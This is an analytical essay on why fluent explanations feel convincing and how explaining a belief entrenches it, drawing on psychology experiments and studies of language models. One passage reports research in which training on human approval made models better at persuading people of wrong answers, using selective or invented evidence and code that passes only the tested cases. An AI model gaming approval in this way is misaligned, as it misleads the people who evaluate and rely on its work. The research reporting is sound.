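Fluency is how easily a person can produce or understand an explanation. Relying on it makes sense if fluent explanations are true more often than hesitant ones, which is probably the case when people give them. A mechanic who has rebuilt a hundred gearboxes can usually say what is wrong with one without hesitating or contradicting himself. Someone who is guessing tends to stumble, especially when questioned. Under those conditions, true explanations are much more likely to be fluent than false ones.

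Fluency is a sign of a sound explanation only if ignorance makes people less fluent. Barristers and salesmen weaken this link by practising speaking fluently. A language model comes close to breaking it, because it can write equally smooth prose about a fact it has retrieved and one it has made up. A reader who has learned from a lifetime of conversation that smooth explanations are usually sound will feel that both are sound.

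Trout, writing long before such models existed, considers the feeling a poor guide even for scientists. He attributes it largely to overconfidence and hindsight bias, and cites confident explanations that turned out to be false. The ancient physician Galen blamed melancholy on black bile, and Ptolemy argued that the changing length of the days made sense only if the Earth lay at the centre of the universe. Trout grants that the feeling has accompanied sound explanations too. The physicist Jean Perrin was almost certain that molecules exist, but he also had evidence, because very different methods that could easily have disagreed had produced the same figures.

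A list of famous errors can't show how often the feeling misleads, because it leaves out the times the feeling was right. Ylikoski objects that Trout cited no experiments on explanation and relied instead on research about overconfidence in general, which critics had challenged.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Keil and his colleague Leonid Rozenblit reported from such experiments that people think they understand how everyday things work in much more depth than they do. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. People learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that only someone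 who knew the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation.

According to Ylikoski, people re-rated their original understanding after each of these stages, and their ratings fell sharply. Many were shocked by how little they knew. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. If they had simply boasted at first and turned modest later, their ratings should have fallen about as much for everything.

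Keil suggested four causes:

- People looking at an object can see how some of its parts connect, and mistake this for something they have memorised.
- Knowing what a part does, such as that brakes stop a car, can feel like knowing how it does it.
- An explanation has no obvious end point, so people can't easily test whether theirs is complete.
- People seldom have to explain how things work, so they have little experience of failing.

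In this experiment, writing an explanation lowered people's confidence because they had to supply every step and found that some were missing. Readers of a finished explanation get no such warning, since somebody else has supplied the steps. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Ylikoski expects scientists to overestimate their understanding too, because they have no expert answer to compare theirs with, and journals that set detailed rules for reporting data and methods set none for explanations.

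### Empty reasons and irrelevant science

If people accept reasons by feel, an empty reason should sometimes work as well as a real one. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this on 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier. An experimenter asked to go first and gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was classed as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

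| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request until the effort involved makes them consider its content. The evidence for this is weak. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% is the difference between 9 people agreeing and 14. If the empty reason had no effect, a gap at least that wide between those two groups would occur about 8% of the time. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

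*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, that did not reproduce the result. In another study from the same paper, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who felt ill, so they were paying attention to what the reason was. Letting a stranger copy a few pages is a small favour, and people may have agreed after hearing an empty reason without finding it convincing.

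In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues came closer to measuring conviction by asking people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some people also read that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation. Such irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not among 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

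In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. People in general barely distinguished explanations from restatements, with good explanations averaging 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. Even some experienced neuroscientists rated bad ones 2 or 3.

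The effect of the neuroscience is real but modest, and it varies with the example. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. But when 887 of their own students rated explanations of the finding about knowledge, they rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest. FORRT's entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, in an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt to reproduce a related 2016 result. That attempt also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect much.

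Length can have a similar effect. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people judged longer explanations more satisfying, although other studies suggest length alone does not account for the appeal of neuroscience. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations that name more causes or attach an empty label to what they explain.

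### How people read an AI's explanation

A language model can easily add length and technical detail to any answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects readers, using GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. For the multiple-choice questions, they took the model's most probable answer and then asked the model to explain it, so the explanations were post-hoc by design. People read each explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

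Readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored about 0.6 with each model, on the same measure used for the probes, where guessing scores 0.5. The probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right; they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and they were better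 at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability.

An AI's explanations can also make people more likely to follow its advice, whether or not the advice is correct. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in a 2021 study in which people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were.

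Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people accept an AI's explanation without checking it when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. Across five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the exit from a maze. When the maze was hard and the explanation easy to check, people accepted less wrong advice than they did without an explanation. A highlighted route, for example, takes only a few seconds to check, because a person just has to see whether it runs through a wall. People also accepted less wrong advice when they stood to earn more for being right.

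Chains of thought are rarely so easy to check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers by DeepSeek's R1 to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problem themselves. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

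| What people saw with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised both, but each percentage comes from only about a hundred judgements, so chance could easily produce a difference of four points. Chance could also explain the seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers among people who saw both sides.

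Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments after R1 had finished, so they could not have recorded how R1 reached its answer.

People accepted an answer 87% of the time when they found its chain of thought helpful, and 36% of the time when they did not. The reported accuracy figures imply that the answer was right in about 55% of the helpful cases and 44% of the others. Helpfulness ratings were therefore a weak guide to whether an answer was right, but were closely related to whether people accepted it. People gave these ratings after deciding on the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

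In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in chains of thought and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. People who agreed more also noticed fewer of the errors. Missing steps were especially hard to spot, perhaps because readers fill such gaps themselves.

### Models as readers

Language models increasingly read explanations too, for example when they summarise conflicting reports. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than most in this field but no longer the latest. The researchers varied whether one source gave only a number or added a plausible description of its methods, with valid statistics,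 impossible statistics or no statistics.

One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the data leave plausible, running from 74.97% to 75.03%. The source had surveyed 2,400 customers. For a sample of that size, the interval should extend this far on either side of 75%:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The reported interval of ±0.03 points is nearly sixty times too narrow. When shown this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

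Inside the thread, the same models mostly accepted the impossible statistics. When the source disagreed with the other three, adding valid statistics to the description of its methods made the models follow it more. Across all the topics, impossible statistics increased its influence by about 74% as much as valid ones did. Technical language from the wrong field had little effect, so the models were not responding to jargon in general. They reasonably gave weight to a description that resembled proper research, but they did not check whether its numbers were possible.

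The models sometimes made the check in their reasoning but did not act on it. On the customer question, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but endorsed the source anyway in roughly half to three-quarters of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" about the interval, then decided to give the source significant weight. On a marketing question, the models seldom identified the flaw even when they saw the claim alone, so they may have failed there because they lacked statistical knowledge.

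Probes on two of the models suggest that the thread changed what the models represented. When a claim appeared alone, a probe could distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, even on a topic it had not been trained on. When the claim appeared in the thread, such probes did little better than chance, but probes for respectable methods still worked.

Telling the models to verify the statistics made most of them trust both the impossible and the valid figures less. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but some models were more selective. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source in question), Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics and only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones.

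### Training on approval

Readers who take fluency for a check can pass the problem on to the models they help to train. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second program to predict these choices, then adjust the model so that its answers score well with that program. Suppose that the model is right with probability *p*, and that people approve of a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then:

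approval = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If a model is right half the time and people approve of 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 60%. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 60% would increase the approval rate to 64%. Raising approval of its wrong answers from 40% to 50%, with no change in accuracy, would increase it to 65%. Training that measures only approval will favour whichever change is easier to make. If people caught every error, wrong answers would earn no approval.

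Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed this effect in 2024 in models that are small by current standards. After training of this kind, the models were no better at answering questions about long passages or at writing programs, but were better at convincing people that their work was correct. People had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Some answers cited selective or invented evidence, and some programs passed the tests people tried but failed others. The researchers had not set out to make the models misleading.

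Two years later, Palod and colleagues suggested that training on approval may be why post-hoc explanations are so persuasive, though their experiment did not test this. Pradhan and Goley found that, in some of their models, the later stages of training strengthened the response to respectable-looking methods without teaching the models to verify numbers. Developers now often use models instead of people to judge answers during training, and a judge with this weakness would reward other models for looking rigorous.

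## Why an explanation holds later judgement in place

Carla went on blaming the release for the server crash after learning that her test of it was worthless. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when someone keeps a belief after losing the evidence that produced it. This is hard to recognise in ordinary life, because the person may have other evidence, and an onlooker can seldom say how far their confidence ought to fall. Experimenters avoid the difficulty by supplying all the evidence themselves and then admitting that they invented it. Participants' confidence in the belief should then return to roughly where it started.

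### Two invented firefighters

In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented feedback on how well they had done. Even after the students learned that the feedback was invented, those who had been told they did well rated their own ability higher than those who had been told they did badly.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended the design to a belief about the world, in this case whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. They gave Stanford students descriptions of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, along with each one's choices between a risky and a cautious option in five dilemmas. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter had preferred the risky options, and half read the reverse. Two cases are almost no evidence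 about a whole profession, but the students readily found the pattern, and each then wrote a page explaining it.

Two-thirds of the students then received a written debriefing. In it, the experimenters said that they had made up the information about the firefighters, that chance had decided which pattern each student saw, that other students had seen the opposite pattern, and that they did not know the true relationship themselves. They then asked all the students, among other questions about their beliefs, what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' choices would be risky. The table gives the percentage for successful firefighters minus the percentage for unsuccessful ones, so a positive number means that students believed risk-takers do better. Ten further students answered without seeing any cases.

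| What the students had read | Without a debriefing | After the debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taker succeeds | +51.8 | +36.0 |
| Cautious person succeeds | −14.2 | −1.3 |
| No cases | +25.5 | – |

Students who saw no cases already thought that risk-takers did better, scoring 25.5. So the score of −1.3, though it looks neutral, is probably about 27 points below where that group started. If the debriefing had worked completely, both groups should have ended near 25.5, but they were still 37 points apart.

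Anderson and colleagues wrote that the students' theories had survived "virtually intact", which is stronger than their figures justify. Without a debriefing, the two groups were 66 points apart on this question, so the debriefing may have removed over 40% of the difference. The drop was not statistically significant, but with only 10 or 20 students in each group, the test could easily have missed a real one.

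Some students gave a general reason in their explanations, describing a firefighter who braves great danger to save people while a cautious colleague stands by, or one who weighs the risks while a reckless colleague rushes in and endangers everyone. Others only restated that the more successful candidate had picked more of one kind of option. Students who gave a general reason held on to the belief more firmly after the debriefing. But the students chose what to write, and those who already found the pattern plausible would have found it easier to think of a reason.

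### Adding and removing the explanation

In a second experiment, the researchers decided who wrote an explanation. They showed 60 students the same cases, and this time the debriefing stated that both firefighters were entirely fictitious. The table shows how far apart the two patterns left the students on each of three questions:

| Question | No explanation, no debriefing | Explanation, then debriefing | No explanation, then debriefing |
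|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices by successful and unsuccessful firefighters | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same for new dilemmas | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (maximum 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The debriefing clearly weakened the belief this time, but some of it survived even among students who had written nothing, and more survived among those who had written an explanation. The effect of writing was statistically significant when the researchers combined the three questions, but not on the first question alone. On that question, writing made almost no difference to students who had read about a successful risk-taker (39.0 with an explanation, 39.5 without), but it made a larger difference to those who had read about a successful cautious person (−35.3 with an explanation, −14.0 without). With ten students in each group, this pattern may be due to chance. If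 it is real, writing an explanation may do most to preserve a belief that the person would not otherwise have held.

No student in this experiment wrote an explanation and then went without the debriefing, so it is also unclear how writing preserved the belief. Writing may have protected the belief from the debriefing, or it may have strengthened the belief beforehand, so that more remained after an equal loss. In the first experiment, where every student wrote an explanation, those who were not debriefed were 66 points apart, compared with 111 points among students who had written nothing. This counts against the idea that writing strengthens a belief from the start, although comparisons between small, separate experiments are unreliable.

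In interviews afterwards, the students described the debriefing accurately, and none suspected that it was untrue. They thought it had little bearing on their beliefs about firefighters, since the pattern they had seen seemed correct to them. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody could be persuaded of the opposite pattern, but other students in the same study had readily believed it.

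The early demonstrations that Anderson and colleagues cite came largely from their own research group. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that beliefs can weaken considerably in some circumstances. In *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, Eriksson and Simpson (2013) asked 96 Americans to imagine telling friends about a remarkable finding from a prestigious journal, then coming across a report that contradicted it. If the report had appeared in a low-ranked journal and the original researchers had not responded, people gave the finding a 79% chance of being right. The figure was 42% if the original researchers had conceded, and 16% if the prestigious journal had also published the report.

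These participants did not explain the finding, and they were judging imaginary events, so the results do not contradict the firefighter experiments. Eriksson and Simpson also asked a different question, whether a particular finding was valid, while the Stanford students had to say what firefighters are like. Someone can accept that two cases are worthless as data and still believe that firefighters are brave, because retracting the data does not remove the explanation.

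### Political opinions that people had not expressed

The face-choice experiment showed that people will give reasons for a choice they did not make. In 2018, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues from the same research group at Lund University in Sweden tested whether such reasons have lasting effects. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, they had 140 people mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of Swedish schools from local councils to the state. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Everyone read the answers aloud and said what position each represented, and half also had to explain why they held it. All participants could change any answer that looked wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232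 more people.

People accepted about half of the moved answers as their own. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. This is how often the new rating fell on the opposite side of the scale from the original one, with the first experiment's figure before the second's:

| Type of answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Moved and accepted | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
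| Moved and corrected | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Not moved | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

People who accepted an answer that researchers had secretly moved, without giving reasons for it, shifted their attitudes by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Those who also gave reasons shifted by about 10 points more. A week later, the shifts were still about 10 points without reasons and 20 points with them. The researchers did not reveal the trick until after the last rating, so people still had the false record of their opinion to go on. The experiment therefore shows what reasons add to a mistaken belief that nobody has corrected, which is not strictly belief perseverance.

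The evidence for the extra 10 points is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The researchers chose at random who had to give reasons, but the participants determined which answers they accepted. Those who had to give reasons corrected more of the moved answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment), so the answers they accepted may have concerned opinions that were easier to shift. Across all the moved answers, accepted or not, having to give reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. An effect limited to accepted answers would look about half as large in this comparison, so these smaller figures are compatible with the extra 10 points. People's initial confidence also did not predict how far they moved, which reduces the concern about selection but does not remove it.

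When people corrected the altered answer, the longer they had spent on it, the more their later ratings leaned towards the position they had rejected. Talking for longer did not shift people further if they had accepted the altered answer. Strandberg and colleagues noticed that people who corrected the answer often began to argue for the displayed position before they realised the mistake. However, some of the measured time was spent making the correction, and people with weaker opinions may have taken longer to spot the error.

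### Explaining a view without holding it

An explanation can affect people even when they don't think the view it supports is their own, or that the event it explains has happened. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues had people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a particular event, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps (an American volunteer programme), might have occurred later in the patient's life. Participants who had explained an event judged it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

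*Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, by Olson, Artenie and colleagues, made a more direct comparison. The 145 students in the study answered questions about experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they might be useful. Each student then explained three answers. One group explained its own answers, another explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and a third explained similarly altered answers that they knew were hypothetical.

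Eighty percent of the students missed the secret changes. A week later, both groups that had explained altered answers expressed less belief in avoidance on those three questions. The change did not spread to other questions on the same scale, or to life satisfaction or depression. Olson and colleagues found no large difference between the deceived students and those who knew, but with fewer than 50 students in a typical group, they could have missed a moderate one. The students who knew may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. All the altered answers favoured facing unpleasant experiences, and the good arguments for that view may have convinced some students on their merits.

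### What keeps the belief in place

Anderson and colleagues favour an account in which the explanation becomes independent evidence for the conclusion. A student devises the explanation to fit the two cases, but it then no longer depends on them. If brave firefighters save people whom timid ones would leave to die, risk-takers should do better at the job whether or not the two firefighters in the cases exist. So when the debriefing reveals that the cases were invented, the student still has a reason to believe the conclusion.

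Another possibility is that explaining an event makes it easier to picture, and people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) proposed this account of the earlier results. To test it, Carroll had students simply imagine an outcome, such as Jimmy Carter winning the coming presidential election. Strandberg and colleagues list his work among studies in which people persuaded themselves through imagination.

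People may also try to stay consistent with what they have said, or infer what they think from what they appear to have said before. The Lund participants who read out an altered answer without giving reasons still moved by about 17 points. Explaining an answer to an experimenter could also make people feel publicly committed to it.

These accounts predict different results in four situations:

| Situation | The explanation is itself support | Explained events are easier to picture | People stay consistent |
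|---|---|---|---|
| Picturing an outcome without explaining it | Little change | Belief rises | Little change |
| Explaining a view known to be someone else's | Belief rises | Belief rises | Little change |
| Accepting a view as one's own without giving reasons | Little change | Little change | Belief rises |
| Learning that the general principle is false | Belief falls | Belief mostly stays | Belief mostly stays |

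The studies by Carroll, by Olson and colleagues and by Strandberg and colleagues address the first three situations, in that order, and suggest that no single mechanism explains everything. Olson and colleagues also propose two mechanisms, one that depends on taking the answer for one's own and another on explaining it. The last situation would test the account that Anderson and colleagues prefer. A researcher could debrief students about the firefighters and then show some of them good evidence that boldness rarely saves anyone at a fire. If their belief rested on the principle that boldness saves people, it should fall well below where the debriefing alone left it. If it rested on the ease of picturing a heroic rescue, the new evidence should make less difference.

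Ana's case could involve all three. After telling her manager that the release caused the crash, she has a theory about memory that would apply to any server, a clear picture of the crash, and a position to defend.

### Whether it is reasonable to keep the belief

The students were arguably entitled to keep some of what they had gained. A student who writes about firefighters may remember a real fire she once read about, or realise for the first time that a rescuer often has only seconds to act. These thoughts draw on real knowledge, and they remain true after the experimenter admits to inventing the cases. Anderson and colleagues accept this. They add that it would be foolish to drop a belief supported by many sources whenever someone challenges one of them, and that no one can call a particular student unreasonable without knowing what else she knew.

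They reply that chance decided which pattern each student saw, so the two groups should have begun with much the same background knowledge. If the students had drawn on all of it, they should have reached similar opinions. Their opinions ended up far apart because each group had searched its memory for support for one conclusion. Risk-taking cannot be both better and worse for firefighters than the students would otherwise have thought, so at least one group had moved in the wrong direction.

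The debriefing also gave each student a reason to distrust her explanation. She now knew that chance had decided which pattern she explained, and she could guess that she would have managed to explain the opposite one too. Finding an explanation should therefore hardly have raised her confidence. Remembering something specific and surprising might justify a larger increase, but she should first ask what she would have remembered if she had been explaining the opposite pattern. Anderson and colleagues suggested having people explain the opposite result as a possible remedy.

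The behaviour of the Lund participants is easier to defend. A person who sees her own survey answer on a screen has good evidence of what she thinks, because tablets rarely alter people's answers. If she gives this record and her memory equal weight, her new rating should fall about halfway between them, and people's ratings a few minutes later did fall roughly there. Strandberg and colleagues therefore deny that their participants were irrational. But the participants who gave reasons moved further still, and they had looked for those reasons because of the record. Someone who treats the record as evidence of her opinion, and then treats the ease of defending that opinion as further evidence, is partly counting the same evidence twice.

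### When a model's answer becomes its input

One source of this effect in a language model is that each new token depends on the text so far, so an answer at the start of a response can influence everything after it. The model has learned from text in which an explanation that follows "No" usually supports "No". If the answer is wrong, the most likely continuation may be a false reason for it.

Zhang, Press and colleagues demonstrated this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), using ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models probably couldn't do enough computation in a single token to check the larger primes or the flight routes, yet their first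 token was "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

The models gave reasons for their wrong answers. GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called the effect snowballing, because an early mistake leads to later ones that the model would not otherwise make.

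The evidence from prime numbers is weaker than the rest because every number in the test was prime. A model that tended to answer no would wrongly deny that the number was prime and then rightly deny that it had the factor. That tendency cannot explain the results for senators and flights, where the models first wrongly answered yes and later rightly answered no.

When the researchers asked the models to think step by step before answering, the errors on the senator questions disappeared, and error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But a mistake in the reasoning could also lead to further mistakes. ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then built the rest of its route on the nonexistent one. In about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made at least one claim that it could identify as false.

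Reasoning models often correct mistakes in their working, as Kang and colleagues found with addition, so writing one token at a time does not make snowballing inevitable. Snowballing also does not explain every false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the latest models at the time still produced confident falsehoods. It traces errors to the objectives developers use in training, and its argument does not depend on next-word prediction.

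A model may also favour an answer before it has written anything. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how strongly three small models preferred one answer to a multiple-choice question when they had to answer directly, then let them reason. They studied Mistral-7B most closely, on common-sense questions. When its initial preference was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer arguments against the other options, and more often argued for its preferred answer. This held back its accuracy on these questions, which was 71% without reasoning and 69% with it. On algebra problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 22% to 34%.

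These are correlations, and a short argument for the preferred answer is often appropriate when a question is easy. Cases where the model started out confidently wrong are more troubling, because reasoning seldom corrected its answer. None of these experiments repeats the debriefing. To test a model for belief perseverance, a researcher could give it the two firefighter cases, ask some copies to explain the pattern, tell all of them that the cases were fictitious, and then compare their predictions. Unlike with a student, she could also delete the explanation from the conversation and ask again.

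### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

An explanation can also affect a different model if developers train that model on it. Developers often have many questions with good answers but no written reasoning. One solution is reverse chain-of-thought generation, in which they give a model both the question and the answer, have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other, and train another model on the result. However, the second model will have to reason without the answer, which the first model had while writing.

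Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the reasoning depended on the answer. The simplest of their three measures counts distinctive words that the reasoning shares with the answer. Another, which they call trajectory anchoring, compares how uncertain a model is about each next token with and without the answer in view:

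dependence = average of [*H*(next token | question, text so far) − *H*(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

*H* stands for uncertainty. The result is zero if seeing the answer doesn't help predict the next token, and large if it helps a lot, even when the text never mentions the answer. The remaining measure is how much easier the answer is to predict after a model reads the reasoning.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer or hint at it. The researchers tried this, along with a harsher version that threatened severe punishment by an "Almighty Ruler". They also tried a method of their own, in which the model first writes an outline. Each line has a label, such as planning, inference or evaluation, and says what to do without giving the result, for example "calculate the ratio" and not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline.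 These were the scores for reasoning by Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on a scale where lower numbers mean less dependence on the answer:

| Instruction | Shared words | Dependence while writing | Answer predictable from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Explain it without revealing it | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
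| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model not to reveal the answer slightly reduced the shared words but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on people trying not to think of a white bear, who have to keep it in mind to check that they are succeeding. A model may similarly have to keep track of an answer to avoid it. Peng and colleagues have not tested this mechanism, but they propose looking inside models to see whether such instructions increase attention to the answer.

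The increase is also uncertain. It was about 11% on this model with the harsher instruction, but less than 3% on the larger Qwen3-8B. Two other instructions of this kind produced no increase, and the effect was not robust on an earlier measure that the researchers later abandoned. It is safer to conclude that telling a model to conceal the answer does little to make its reasoning independent of that answer. The outline worked better on both models, although they could see the answer throughout, which could still influence the final text.

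The researchers then trained other models on the different kinds of reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70% to 33% after it learned from ordinary backward reasoning, and to 40% after it learned from reasoning based on outlines. The training questions contained little mathematics of this kind, which probably explains much of the fall, since both versions scored lower. The difference between the two versions is better evidence about backward reasoning, but it amounts to about two of the test's 30 problems. The training was better suited to a set of 750 open-ended requests, on which the outlines raised the model's score from 50.8 to 56.3. Concealing the answer raised it only to 51.5, or 52.8 with the threats, and lowered the model's scores in long conversations, where its later replies had to be consistent with earlier ones.

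## When reasons found afterwards are legitimate

Developers can pass on a fault when they train a model on reasoning that another model wrote backwards from an answer. People also learn from reasons they invent after the fact, and Cushman thinks this usually does them good. In *Rationalization is rational*, he asks why evolution would have left people with a tendency to make up reasons for what they have done and then believe them. His answer has four steps:

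1. Instincts, habits and social norms tend to produce useful actions, because natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped them.
2. People can't draw on this information when they reason, because an instinct to do something includes no belief about why it is worth doing.
3. A person can recover some of the information by working out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational.
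4. If she adopts those beliefs and desires, she will make better decisions later.

In one of Cushman's examples, a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. Wondering why, she concludes that snakes are dangerous. This is false as an explanation, because she had no such belief when she recoiled, but it is a sound belief about snakes. It is also more useful to her than the instinct, because she can apply it elsewhere, for instance by keeping a child away from long grass. Cushman calls such explanations useful fictions.

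She could also have explained the jump by deciding that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman uses Bayes' rule to show why she should not:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

A belief becomes more credible if it would have made the action sensible, but it also has to be plausible to begin with. Suppose someone who recoils from a snake had given snakes a 20% chance of being dangerous, and thinks a sensible, well-informed person would recoil from 90% of dangerous animals and 10% of harmless ones. Her own recoil should raise her estimate to 69%. Crossbows would explain her recoil equally well, but that explanation remains absurd. Cushman thinks people may sometimes do a calculation like this, and that simpler mental processes approximate it in other cases.

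The calculation treats the woman as if she had been well informed when she jumped, so it leads her to the truth only if the instinct distinguishes dangerous animals from harmless ones. If people recoiled from both equally often, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her jump would be no evidence about snakes.

### Objections to the four steps

In a commentary on Cushman's article, Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg doubt that non-rational influences are a good guide in modern life. Someone who drives to work soon adjusts his habits if he moves from Boston to Brisbane, because he gets constant feedback, but someone saving for retirement gets almost none. The Weinbergs imagine a worker who unconsciously copies older colleagues, who save little because they have generous pensions. If he knew he was copying them, he might notice that his own pension is worse, but a rationalisation hides the copying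 from him. In his reply, Cushman accepts that instincts, norms and habits may now go out of date faster than they once did, but suggests that people may adjust how far they trust each influence as circumstances change. Ana's hunches about server crashes are like the driver's habits only if she usually finds out what caused a crash.

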